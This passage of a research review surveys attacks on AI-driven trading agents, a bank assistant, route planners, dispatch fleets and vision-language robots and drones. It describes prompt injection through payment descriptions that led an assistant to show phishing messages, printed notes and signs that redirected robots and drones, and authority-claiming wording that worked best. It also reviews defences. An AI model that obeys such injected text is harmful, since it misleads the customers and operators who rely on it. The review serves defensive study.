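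Wang and Saxena describe two further experiments with different attackers. Rizvani and colleagues altered one day of headlines with lookalike characters and hidden text, which cut a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. AutoRedTrader used the target agent's responses to improve its misinformation and succeeded 26.67 per cent of the time on Bitcoin data. The studies' methods differ too much to give a typical figure, but all of them found that an outsider's text could change trades. Adding more agents did not reliably prevent this.

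### Changed decisions and lost money

An attack may change a trading decision without costing the investor money. In Na and colleagues' test, the attack on the risk manager changed 97.2 per cent of decisions, yet the typical successful attack left the portfolio's final value unchanged. An order to sell, for example, has no effect on an account that holds no shares. Sustained attacks did more damage. False news cut the majority-voting system's lead over a buy-and-hold strategy from 12.27 percentage points to 0.27.

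In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a single false report also made little difference to investors' wealth. Repeated false reports let the attacker control the trades, but whether those trades made money depended on share prices. Repeated good news made the agent commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend each time, yet investors ended up $1,309 richer on average, largely because one share rose sharply. Repeated bad news cost them an average of $309.

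An attacker would have to trade to profit, but the one in Wang and Saxena's threat model has no capital or brokerage account. The paper's success rates therefore measure how easily someone can disrupt an agent's trading, not whether the attack is profitable.

Attackers can also make money more directly, by getting the agent to send it to them. Na and colleagues cite a case from March 2025 in which fraudulent prompts reportedly led an AI trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. The attacker gave the agent an order and did not need to deceive it about the market.

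### When many agents read the same news

Many agents making the same trade at once can do more harm to the market as a whole than to any single investor. The usual example is from 2013, when the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers, posted a false Associated Press tweet saying that President Obama had been injured. Wang and Saxena's review attributes the sudden fall in share prices that followed to automated systems that acted on one unverified headline. In a later, more cautious study, they write that they know of no published estimate of how many automated systems were involved.

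Language models could make such a reaction more uniform. Human traders disagree about the news and notice it at different times, so when some sell, others are usually willing to buy. Agents that read the same feed, run on the same few models and have similar instructions may all place sell orders at once.

The review tested this with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model managed 300 shares in one company and received a false, unsourced report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases and the other two in every case, and they nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the report, Luna never traded. The test also fills a gap in the later study, whose agent was already planning to sell any shares it owned.

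The researchers then replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time on a fake press release that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 2000. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name in the 2013 tweet with "the President", DeepSeek sold in 99 per cent of decisions and Gemini in 96 per cent, while Luna nearly always held and said that the report needed confirmation. When the tweet named Obama, Gemini sold only 28 per cent of the time, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini seems to have recognised the old story but not to have become any better at judging new ones.

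To see what such decisions would do to a price, the review simulated an hour of trading in one share worth $100. Each second, the price changed by

Δ*p* = *λ* × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where *λ* is the price change per share and rises when the market is volatile. Other traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar by which the price was below $100. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as TradingAgents, a popular academic design, takes.

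A rough calculation shows why a few hundred agents are enough. The false headline reaches 14 in 15 of them. If there are 400 agents and all those it reaches sell 300 shares each, 112,000 shares are sold within one 240-second cycle, or about 467 a second. The other traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is too low, so they match these sales only when it is about $5.80 too low. In the simulation the price fell further, to an average low of about $90.40, partly because the shares were sold in blocks of 300 and each block moved the price more as the market became volatile.

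With agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the price fell by at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs with 100 agents, 92 per cent with 200 and all runs with 300. The result depends heavily on timing. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13 per cent of runs, but 600 did in 97 per cent. Splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Giving the agents five different investor personalities had a similar effect.

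The simulated market was also so thin that sales of about $12 million over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. Crashing a deeper market would take proportionally more agents. Wang and Saxena calculate that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times as deep, would be only 1 per cent of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and make decisions as if they ran the same model. Nobody has published data on how similar the holdings, models and news feeds of real accounts are. The tests show that models from different companies can react alike to the same false report, but a crash caused by real accounts remains a projection.

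Checking a report against a second source would stop the simulated crash if every agent did it, but when the second source wrongly confirmed the headline for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 per cent of runs. Checking only the name of the source would help even less, because the real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service. As their papers describe them, none of the 15 designs in the review combines a second-source check with a record of where the report came from. Fixed trading halts and loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes even when half the agents acted on the false report.

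### Instructions in a bank transfer

Even a banking assistant that doesn't trade reads text from strangers, because anyone who sends a customer money can write the payment description. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how they used payment descriptions to attack the assistant of Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

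In one attack, the sender of a €0.02 transfer put a prompt injection in its description. When the customer asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the bank's software gave the model this description along with the other payment records. The assistant then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message could mention real transactions, and it would appear inside the bank's app, where customers have little reason to suspect it.

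The assistant had filters against malicious text, but they missed this attack because the description looked like ordinary payment data and contained no familiar phrase such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. This is a reason to be cautious about the 14 per cent success rate of injected instructions on Wang and Saxena's trading agent, since those instructions mostly used familiar phrases. A trading agent also has only a few possible actions, whereas an assistant that writes free text can mislead a customer in many ways.

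Vissers and Van hamme discussed several fixes with the bank: giving the model fewer payment descriptions, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in the answers and watching for unusual behaviour. They say that they and the bank confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the problem. They do not say how many attempts the attack took or whether any real customer received such a message.

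The published evidence comes from the testers, whose firm, Blue41, sells monitoring for AI agents. A second version on Blue41's website gives the same account without naming the bank. bunq (2025) announced an upgrade to its assistant, Finn, and said that Finn had answered millions of queries in two years. The announcement came four months before the account that names the bank, too early to confirm or dispute it. Blue41 does not say whether the assistant tested was Finn.

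The account is more believable because Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar attack at another bank, the security firm's own business bank, which it does not name. The assistant's answers could contain code that the customer's browser would run. The testers delivered the malicious text in an uploaded invoice and in the references of two one-cent payments. Payment references don't allow some characters that such code needs, but the language model could restore them.

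The code ran with the customer's access to the bank. In the test it retrieved only an email address, but according to Positive Security, the bank's extra login checks were the only barrier to emptying the account. The firm reported the flaw on 13 July 2026 and confirmed two days later that the bank seemed to have fixed it. The demonstration with payment references was less complete than the one with the invoice, because the testers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own message to avoid sending many suspicious payments through a live banking system. They therefore did not show that an innocent question would have been enough.

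## False traffic data, false positions and misleading signs in logistics

Text written by a stranger can cause a banking assistant to make errors. A route planner is similarly vulnerable because it relies on travel times and positions reported by other people's devices. In false data injection, an attacker supplies false values for this data.

### How a false delay causes a real one

Traffic models often estimate the time it takes to drive along a road with a formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads:

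*W* = *f* · (1 + *b*(*n*/*c*)ᵖ)

Here *f* is the travel time on an empty road, *n* the number of vehicles on it and *c* its capacity. The constants *b* and *p* determine how sharply the time rises as the road fills. Common values are 0.15 for *b* and 4 for *p*.

Suppose roads A and B both lead from a depot to the same part of town. They have the same capacity, and each takes 12 minutes when empty. Each carries 0.8 times its capacity, so the trip takes 12 × (1 + 0.15 × 0.8⁴), or about 12.7 minutes. An attacker feeds the navigation service a false delay on road A. Drivers switch to road B until its load reaches 1.5 times its capacity and its true travel time reaches 21.1 minutes. The few drivers left on road A take 12.0 minutes. The average trip across both roads rises from 12.7 minutes to about 20.5.

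The false report has caused real congestion on road B, so anyone who checked that road would find nothing wrong with the data.

The attack has limits. To keep drivers off road A, the service must show it as slower than road B, which requires a false delay of at least 9.1 minutes. The roads must also already be busy. If each road started at 30% of its capacity and all the traffic moved to road B, the trip would take 12.2 minutes instead of 12.0.

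In a well-known demonstration in 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a wagon with 99 smartphones along a street while using Google Maps, as Eghtesad, Li and colleagues recount in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2024). The app marked the street as heavily congested and suggested other routes. Weckert needed no access to anyone's software. This is good evidence that false readings could get into a major service at the time, but the demonstration covered only one street and does not show that the same trick would work today.

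The same paper cites a survey of about 3,300 people on how they would react to fake text messages and road signs. Based on the answers, such messages could put up to an estimated 5,000 extra vehicles on Chicago's main roads. The false information in this case misleads drivers directly rather than through an automated planner. A delivery firm's vans could still get stuck in the resulting traffic, even if its own planner used accurate data.

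### The routing game

A defender can look for travel times that depart from the normal pattern, but an attacker who expects this can keep the false delays within the normal range. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) treats the problem as a game between an attacker and a detector.

The attacker sees the whole road network and every vehicle's location and destination. At each step, the attacker can add a false delay to any road's displayed travel time, aiming to maximize the total travel time of all vehicles. The 2024 paper gave the attacker a fixed budget of false delay, but the new paper sets no limit because larger delays are easier to detect, which gives the attacker a reason to keep them small.

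The detector sees only the displayed times, including a short history, and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack. The detector tries to minimise

total travel time + *C* × number of false alarms

where *C* is the cost of a false alarm. With a low *C*, the detector will raise the alarm at the slightest oddity, and the service will keep throwing away good live data. With a high *C*, it will tolerate an attack for longer.

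Apart from that cost, whatever one side gains the other loses, so the game can be treated as zero-sum. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Either side may choose at random among several strategies, which prevents the opponent from preparing for just one.

There are far too many possible strategies to list, so the researchers build up a collection. They start with no attack and no detection. They train an attacker by trial and error against the current detectors, train a detector against the current attackers, work out the best mix of strategies for each side, and repeat. The procedure is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only if each newly trained strategy is the best possible reply. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee the best reply, but the researchers report that the process settled after a few rounds.

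Simulated drivers don't all follow the app. The probability that a driver takes a road is proportional to *e*^(−*θC*ᵣ), where *C*ᵣ is the displayed time to the destination by that road and *θ* measures how closely drivers follow the displayed times. If *θ* is 0.2 per minute, 14 per cent of drivers still take a road that the app shows as 9 minutes slower than the only alternative.

| Road network | Gain of the equilibrium attack over the best simpler attack | Gain of the equilibrium detector over the best alternative | Reported limit on the change in travel time |
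|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 16 road segments | 19% | 4% | 35% |
| Artificial, 55 road segments | 11% | 34% | 24% |
| Sioux Falls, 76 road segments | 22% | 14% | 38% |

The last column is ambiguous. According to the results section, the detector limits deviations in total travel time "by" these percentages, but the conclusion has "to" 34 per cent. Since the figures come from a comparison with normal traffic, they probably mean that even with the detector, the worst attack increased total travel time by 24 to 38 per cent. If so, the detector limits the attack's effect but is far from preventing it.

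Some of the assumptions favour the attacker, who can see every trip and alter the data for every road. Someone with a wagon of phones could do neither. Other assumptions favour the detector, because a correct alarm restores accurate data at once, whereas a real service would have to fall back on historical averages or trusted road sensors. Eghtesad and colleagues also argue that a detector trained this way can learn to ignore ordinary congestion from crashes and public events, but their simulations barely tested this because they varied the number of vehicles on each route by only 0.05 per cent. The largest network, the usual research model of Chicago, is also small, with 2,950 road segments.

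### False positions at sea

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the timing of radio signals. Jamming drowns out those signals, so the receiver usually can't calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with fake ones, so the receiver reports a false position as if it were true.

Ships broadcast their position, course and speed to each other and to the shore through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which takes the position from the ship's own receiver. A false position from one receiver can therefore appear on many other screens.

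*GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident on 29 January 2026 in which seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach reported by radio that they had lost GPS. AIS data from at least seven vessels showed sudden jumps in position. One container ship appeared to be travelling at more than 100 knots, and another vessel's AIS went silent for nearly an hour. The disturbance covered more than 100 miles, including the lanes that separate traffic entering and leaving the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach.

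All the ships reached port safely. It was a clear night, and the largest jumps lasted only a few minutes. The local harbour safety committee recorded a GPS test as the likely cause, and Haley and Goward think the most probable source was a scheduled test at a nearby military range, so there was probably no attacker. The interference affected human navigation, and the account mentions no automated decision that went wrong. Haley and Goward both have an interest in the subject. Haley advises a technology company, and Goward is president of the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), which campaigns for backups to GPS.

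Software could easily have rejected the container ship's data. If a ship's reported position moves one nautical mile in 30 seconds, its implied speed is 120 knots, which no container ship can reach. A patient attacker would avoid such jumps. If the false position drifted from the true one at one knot, the drift could pass for the effect of a current, and after an hour the ship would be a nautical mile from the position its instruments showed.

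Interference is common elsewhere. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on research from Georgia Tech, and begins with the grounding of the *MSC Antonia* off Jeddah in May 2025. Even if a false position caused the grounding, the case alone would show that spoofing can endanger a ship, but not that it can corrupt a planning program. Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the British government advised the sector to prepare for disruption and practise navigating without satellites, which is also advice mainly for crews rather than for people who run planning programs.

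### False positions in a dispatch system

A dispatch program uses vehicles' reported locations to decide which vehicle gets each job, so a false location can directly affect its decisions. *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fleet in which some vehicles report false locations to attract jobs and then never do them.

The dispatcher considers only vehicles that seem able to reach a customer before the deadline. Its more careful versions assign as many requests as possible and then minimise total travel time. Suppose an honest van is 4 minutes from a customer, and a hostile vehicle is 15 minutes away but reports that it is already at the pickup point. The dispatcher calculates a travel time of zero for the hostile vehicle and assigns it the job. The customer waits until the deadline passes and the system cancels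 the request.

The simulation covered four days in San Francisco's financial district, with demand based on real taxi records. About 1.02 requests arrived each minute, and each took a vehicle up to 33.9 minutes on average. The fleet therefore needed at least 1.02 × 33.9 vehicles, which the researchers rounded up to 35. They then added hostile vehicles, such as 15 to make up 30 per cent of the enlarged fleet. All 35 honest vehicles were still working, so the harm came from bad assignments rather than a shortage of vehicles.

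Cancellations kept accumulating, but the queue of waiting requests levelled off because every request eventually left it, either served or cancelled. A manager who watched only the queue would have thought the system was coping. If the system cancelled requests after 40 minutes, a fleet that served nobody would still have a steady queue of about 41 requests.

Attackers generally did the most damage when they knew where the honest vehicles were and how the dispatcher worked, because they could predict which requests those vehicles would get and claim them first. A dispatcher that kept reassigning vehicles on their way to a customer was especially vulnerable to well-informed attackers, because each new false report could send honest vehicles somewhere else. Fixed assignments prevented this, but they let a hostile vehicle block a request until its deadline.

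The study measures damage as a running total of the queue length plus all cancellations so far, so its results do not directly show what share of orders was lost. The simulated dispatcher also never learns, whereas a real firm would probably notice a driver who always claims to be at the pickup point and never collects anything. The study did not test a more careful attacker, who might do most jobs properly and drop only some.

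The earlier paper *Provably Stable Multi-Agent Routing with Bounded-Delay Adversaries in the Decision Loop* (Francos, Garces and Gil, 2025) looks at drivers who do the work but deliberately take too long. It calculates what share of such drivers a fleet can tolerate and how many extra vehicles would make up for them. It found that a fleet could recover with fewer extra vehicles than it had slow drivers. A rough calculation with the figures above shows that this is because a slow driver still does most of a driver's work. If 10 of the 35 drivers add 10 minutes to every job, the fleet can handle about 0.97 requests a minute, slightly less than demand, and two more honest vehicles close the gap. Nobody falsifies data in this case, so it serves only as a comparison for the false-location attack.

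### Notes that redirect a sorting robot

Some newer robots use a vision-language model to look at a scene and plan what to do. These robots may also read any text in view, so an attacker can inject a prompt by writing it on a sheet of paper. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a sorting task.

The researchers photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three baskets. Fruit belonged in the blue basket, vegetables in the green one and everything else in the red one. They placed a printed note below the baskets, gave the photograph to a model and asked it which item the robot should pick up and where it should go. They tested 20 malicious notes and one harmless one with three table layouts, three versions of the command and three models, and repeated each combination ten times, for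 5,670 trials. They counted an attack as successful only if the model made the choice the note was meant to cause.

Overall, the attacks succeeded in 29.4 per cent of trials on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.0 per cent on GPT-4o and 5.0 per cent on Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused an error of this kind.

Success rates varied widely between notes. Five that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes that invoked the authority of an operator, a safety rule or the system itself worked in 57 to 80 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. An attacker would choose one of those, so the averages understate the danger. The most effective note worked in 80 per cent of trials across the three models. Even if the other two models followed it every time, Qwen must have followed it in at least 40 per cent of trials, far above its average.

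One note said that the correct basket was out of service. This attack succeeded in 89 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and 82 per cent on Gemini, but only 3 per cent on Qwen. The researchers class it as a false claim of authority, but it also resembles information injection, because avoiding the basket would be sensible if the note were true.

The attacks succeeded more often when the robot's command spelled out the whole sorting rule. The success rate was 41.2 per cent on Gemini and 31.8 per cent on GPT-4o, compared with 21.3 and 19.2 per cent with the simplest command. Notes meant to rewrite the rule worked only when the command had stated one.

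The team also searched the models' explanations for references to the note. Nearly every successful attack (99.9 per cent) came with one. The success rate is then roughly the share of trials in which the model mentioned the note, multiplied by how often it obeyed a note it had mentioned:

- GPT-4o: 35.1% × 76.7% ≈ 27%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 52.1% × 56.4% ≈ 29%
- Qwen3-VL-32B: 24.2% × 20.7% ≈ 5%

GPT-4o mentioned the notes less often than Gemini but followed them more often when it did mention them. The first percentage in each line may understate how often the model detected the notes, because a model can detect a note without mentioning it.

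The researchers tried three defences. In the first, they instructed the model to ignore any text in the scene. In the second, they asked the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan followed the original command, and let it correct the plan. In the third, they used text-recognition software to find writing in the photograph and cover it with a plain colour.

| Model | No defence | Told to ignore text | Plan checked | Text covered |
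|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the defences made the robot worse at sorting plastic fruit, but that task requires no reading. A warehouse robot that has to read shelf numbers or parcel labels could not do its job with all the text covered, and an instruction to ignore text could cause similar trouble. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but did not measure it. They also did not design new notes to get past the defences, so the zeros do not show how well the defences would work against an adaptive attack.

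No robot moved in the experiment, and the models planned from still photographs. The researchers set the models to give their most repeatable answers, so running each situation ten times added little information. It is safer to count the results as 180 different attack situations per model than as 1,800 independent trials.

### Signs aimed at drones and cars

In the first physical-world attacks on camera systems, researchers used patterns instead of words. Stickers on a stop sign, or a printed patch beside an object, could make an image classifier misidentify the sign or object. These perturbation attacks have to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. Readable signs are more robust to such changes because a vision-language model can read them from many positions, as a person can.

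*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for designing such signs. A program searches for effective wording and colours together, using several photographs of the scene so that the sign doesn't depend on one exact view. The attacker cannot touch the vehicle or see inside its model, but can query the model beforehand and knows the operator's instructions to it.

The team tested GPT-4o and a small open model, InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks: choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, deciding what a car should do in traffic, and finding a particular police car with a drone. The table gives the share of images for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The program had not used any of these images to design the signs.

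| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

The driving attack added only about 18 percentage points to InternVL's error rate, which makes the model look more resistant, but it often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present. The authors suggest that the signs worked better on GPT-4o because it is better at reading. If so, improving a model's reading could make it easier to attack in this way.

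Wording mattered more than appearance, but both contributed. On the original landing images, signs succeeded against GPT-4o 6.3 per cent of the time with poorly chosen words and optimised colours, 25.5 per cent with well-chosen words and plain colours, and 72.8 per cent with the full method. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English could also mislead the driving model, so people nearby might not understand the instructions on a sign.

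In a flight simulator, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. When there was a sign on the debris-covered roof, the drone went there in 92 per cent of runs. This is stronger evidence than a result from a single photograph, because the view and the light changed as the drone flew, but it comes from one pair of roofs.

The team also tested printed signs with a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly directed the car to continue in 4.3 per cent of cases. A sign on the vehicle in front raised that to 87.8 per cent, and a sign at the side of the path raised it to 92.5 per cent. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4 per cent to 54.3 per cent with the sign on the vehicle and 42.1 per cent with the sign beside the path. In one example, GPT-4o's response included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then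 cited the sign as evidence that it was safe.

An attacker may not need to know what the machine's user has asked it to do. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, chose their text in advance and placed it where a model was likely to attend to it, without querying the system under attack. They report success rates of 70 to 98 per cent in simulations with ten models, and over 80 per cent with a camera on a real ground vehicle, despite changes in distance, lighting and blur. They also found that models were more likely to follow a sign that addressed them by their assigned name.

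These experiments show that printed words can override the other visual information a model receives. They do not measure how often commercial delivery drones or self-driving cars would fail, and those vehicles may use different models and have separate systems to prevent collisions. Neither GPT-4o nor InternVL2.5 was among the strongest models by December 2026.

### Signs that a machine should obey

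A machine that ignored every sign would resist all these attacks, but it would also miss genuine road-closure notices. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, therefore tested seven models with both useful messages, such as a warning that an appliance was out of order, and misleading ones, such as an instruction to throw away what the agent was holding. Their agents edited pictures or planned household tasks.

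Without a defence, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading messages in the main comparison, but it followed only 3.7 per cent of the useful ones, so its apparent resistance was mostly a failure to act on what it had read. GPT-4o followed 65.0 per cent of the useful messages and 8.0 per cent of the misleading ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed misleading messages slightly more often than useful ones, at 11.5 per cent and 9.3 per cent.

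In the team's own defence, one agent reports the text in the scene, another decides whether it deserves attention, and a third makes the plan. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97.0 per cent of the useful messages and still none of the misleading ones. GPT-4o followed 99.0 per cent of the useful messages and 0.7 per cent of the misleading ones. The defence worked less well with the small open model DeepSeek-VL, which followed only 38.0 per cent of the useful messages.

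This is a much better result than covering up all the text, but it depends on an attentive reader being able to tell malicious messages from genuine ones. An order to throw something away is suspicious in itself, but a false notice that a warehouse aisle is closed can look as genuine as a false news report. The judging agent would need some evidence of where the notice came from.

### Warehouse fleets, forecasts and prices

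The evidence is thinnest for the parts of logistics that customers rarely see. None of the studies above tests an attack on a system that forecasts demand or sets freight prices. If a shop orders stock according to its average sales over seven days and normally sells 100 items a day, 70 fake orders on one day would raise the forecast to 110. False vehicle positions could similarly make lorries look scarce and push up a price that depends on supply. Both examples are hypothetical, and real systems may remove cancelled orders or limit how fast a price can change.

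There is some indirect evidence for warehouses. Francos and colleagues suggest that their measure of missed deadlines could apply to warehouse orders, but they tested it only on passenger transport. The sorting experiment resembles warehouse work, but it used plastic fruit on a table. Its relevance to warehouses also depends on the type of robot. In *SoK*, a review of 96 papers, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish robots that use large AI models from traditional industrial robots that follow programmed paths. A written note will not affect a robot that cannot interpret language, although false sensor readings and insecure communications can still mislead it.

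A warehouse would usually have many robots, and a single planner may direct them all. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) studied this arrangement in a simulated kitchen in *When Prompts Control Robots*. One language model, GPT-4o-mini, received every robot's observations in the same input and chose each robot's action. The researchers added malicious text to one robot's task or observations to try to make the robots break a mug and an egg, or carry out a four-step sequence that ended with a knife inside a closed microwave.

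Text aimed at one robot also changed what other robots did, because the planner processed all the input together. Giving each robot a separate call to the model made the attack less successful but did not prevent it. The researchers inserted the text directly into the planner's input, so the test did not account for errors a robot's camera might make when reading a sign. They also ran each attack only five times. A warehouse fleet with a similar shared planner could have the same weakness, but no experiment here has measured how often a note on a shelf would disrupt a working fleet.

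## Defences in the model and on its inputs

A hospital or bank can change the model so that malicious inputs affect it less, or it can screen the inputs. Either step can make the system worse at its ordinary work, as most defences do. For example, covering all the text in a photograph stopped written notes from misdirecting a sorting robot, but it would also stop a warehouse robot from reading labels.

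### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. The aim is to find parameters *θ* that keep the loss low even on the worst permitted change to each training example:

minimise over *θ* the average of max *L(θ, x + δ, y)*, with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

For each batch of images, the training program runs an attack such as projected gradient descent on the current model to approximate the maximum. It then adjusts *θ* to give the right answers on the altered images, and repeats the process with new attacks on the updated model. Ten rounds of attack add ten gradient calculations to every training step, so the method is slow. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacks have to be new each time because image models trained on a fixed set of altered images quickly failed against other attacks.

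Even then, the protection is partial. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained a network to resist changes of several sizes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The network classified 94.2 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.6 per cent when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, to 69.4 per cent at 4 levels and to 48.3 per cent at 8. MedFocusLeak, the attack on medical scans described earlier, changed patches of background by up to 16 levels.

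Adversarial training can greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. In *VanillaBench* (2026), adversarially trained models classified 50 to 84 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with a reference of about 94 per cent for ordinary models. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, but adversarially trained models were still substantially less accurate than ordinary models of the same design.

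One explanation, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes to Ilyas and colleagues, is that models rely on features that help predict the right class but that a small change can disturb. Adversarial training makes a model rely less on these features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) argues that medical images are full of them, so a scan classifier trained this way may be discarding diagnostic information.

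As described earlier, Raff and colleagues calculated that a defence that lowers a 95 per cent accurate model's accuracy by ten percentage points is worthwhile only if attackers target more than a tenth of the model's predictions. Few hospitals or banks are likely to face attacks at that rate.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no formal guarantee, as *CalCErt* (2026) points out. Randomised smoothing does, for one kind of change. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier *f* on each copy and returns the most common answer. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the smoothed classifier *g* as

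*g(x)* = the class *c* for which *P(f(x + η) = c)* is highest

where *η* is noise from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap. The share of copies in each class can therefore change only a little. Suppose the most common class has probability *pA* and the runner-up *pB*. No change smaller than the certified radius *R* can alter the answer:

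*R* = (*s*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *s* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The guarantee holds inside that radius even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence.

A radius of 0.64 is small when an attacker can change the whole image. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. In a colour image with 150,000 values, an attacker who changes them all equally reaches 0.64 by changing each by only 0.4 brightness levels out of 255. Changing each by 8 levels, which a person might still miss, gives a size of about 12, or 19 times the radius.

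A larger radius needs more noise or a more consistent vote. Noise of 0.5 is half the full range from black to white, so developers usually have to train the classifier on noisy images, which can reduce its accuracy on clean ones. Showing that a vote is consistent takes many copies, because *g* can only estimate *pA* from a sample. If all 100 copies in a sample agree, the lower bound on *pA* (at 99.9 per cent confidence) is only 0.933 and the radius is 0.75. If all of 100,000 agree, the radius is about 1.9. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual requirement at tens of thousands of passes through the model per input. At 10 milliseconds a pass, 50,000 passes take more than eight minutes on one processor, which is far too long for a card payment. The paper's method cuts the computation by nearly a factor of ten.

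The guarantee is also only that the answer won't change, and the answer may have been wrong to begin with. It doesn't cover a swapped scan, a true glucose reading of 90 changed to 300, or a sentence added to a referral letter. Researchers have extended smoothing to some other changes, such as rotations, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that the original method was for classification. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a medical vision-language model by taking the most common final answer, which works only if the answers are short enough to compare.

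### Detectors and false alarms

A detector tries to recognise malicious inputs without changing the model. Because malicious inputs are usually rare, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a hospital system receives a million documents, of which 10 contain an attack. A detector that catches 95 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of clean documents would, on average, flag 9 or 10 of the attacks and about 10,000 clean documents.

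- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real. If the system blocks every flagged document, it will block about 10,000 genuine ones to stop nine or ten attacks. If staff review the alerts, they will soon learn to expect a false alarm. To make half the alerts real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 105,000. On a channel where 1 per cent of inputs were malicious, nearly half of the same detector's alerts would be real.

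Most detectors check the input or the answer. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, examined the model's internal state instead. A second model translated the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B into plain language, and a third judged that description without seeing the input. In one attack, text hidden in a hospital discharge letter made Gemma leave out the patient's disease. The third model caught 49 of 50 cases from the descriptions but only 2 of 50 from the answers, which read like ordinary reassurance.

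Another attack made the model recommend a particular drug. Its most covert form worked in all 50 letters. The judge detected seven of these attacks from the model's internal state and none from its answers. It also raised a false alarm on about one of 50 clean letters. At that rate, a million clean letters would produce 20,000 false alarms, and 50 letters are far too few to show that the true rate is lower.

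### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Developers also try to teach language models which parts of their input have authority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's order: the system's instructions come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and last any text that a tool returns, such as a web page. Let *B*₀ be all possible answers and *Cᵢ* the answers that source *i* allows. Going down the order,

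*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁* ∩ *Cᵢ* if some answer satisfies both, and otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ₋₁*

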